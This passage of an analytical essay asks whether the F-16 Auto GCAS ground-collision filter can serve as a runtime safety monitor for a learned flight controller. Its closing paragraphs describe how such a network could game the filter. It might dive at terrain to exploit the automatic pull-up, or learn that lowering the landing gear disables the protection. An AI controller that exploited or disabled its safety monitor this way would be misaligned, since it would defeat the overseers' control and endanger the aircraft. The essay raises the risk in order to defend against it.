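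Blaming the hardware stops one faulty sensor from turning pilots against a sound design, but it could also lead them to overlook a flaw in the software. The Air Force researchers wanted pilots' trust to match the system's actual reliability, and they followed the interviews with a large survey. These can identify the events that pilots say changed their minds. Records of how often pilots override the system or switch it off, before and after a nuisance activation, would show whether their behaviour changed too.

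### What carries over to a learned controller

Auto GCAS responds to a jet's predicted path regardless of who or what is flying, so it would trigger the same recovery whether a pilot or a neural network dived at a hillside. Its service record therefore supports using prediction-based switching to keep a learned controller from flying into well-mapped ground, at least on an aircraft that engineers can model as well as the F-16.

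NASA's broader work on runtime monitors grew out of Auto GCAS and led to the standard ASTM F3269. Hook and Skoog write that the Federal Aviation Administration greeted this work as "the golden ring for certifying autonomy". That praise is too generous if it rests on the F-16 record, which covers only one stationary hazard, the ground.

Other aircraft are harder to avoid than terrain because they move. Within three seconds, a fighter that starts a level 5 g turn could be more than 200 metres from where it would have been in straight flight. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a separate system for avoiding mid-air collisions, and a combined version that handles both hazards. Lockheed Martin projects that these systems will save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years, but an Air Force Research Laboratory article from when the ground system had saved 10 aircraft described the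 combined version as only "near transition".

A filter that enforces several limits also needs a way to choose between them. In Castrejon's article, Kerianne Hobbs calls combining different safety systems "one of the biggest challenges right now". Hook and Skoog favour several simple monitors over one complex monitor because simple ones are easier to verify and more robust. Unlike NASA's drones, Auto GCAS has no rule for ranking dangers, so its record can't show whether such rules work.

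The number of interventions may differ even more. Suppose that one recovery in 1,000 fails. With human pilots who need saving once in 86,000 hours, the filter would fail about once in 86 million flight hours. If a network steered toward the ground once a minute, the same filter would fail about once in 17 hours. Auto GCAS has worked well as a rarely used last resort, but this is poor evidence that a filter can safely correct its primary controller constantly.

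The three pilots who blacked out could not resist the recovery while unconscious, and they helped with it once they woke up. A network, however, could keep commanding a dive throughout the recovery and resume diving as soon as it regained control.

Training could make this worse if it rewarded the network for using the filter. For example, a network might learn to dive at a hillside because the automatic 5 g pull-up gave it a quick way to change direction. If it controlled the landing gear handle, it might also learn by trial and error that lowering the gear disables the protection. The 2014 crash showed that this rule can be dangerous even when no pilot intends to exploit it. Engineers who adapt Auto GCAS for a learned controller should therefore prevent the network from disabling the filter through the gear rule, the override or any other means. They should then test whether the network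 dives at the ground more often when the filter is on.
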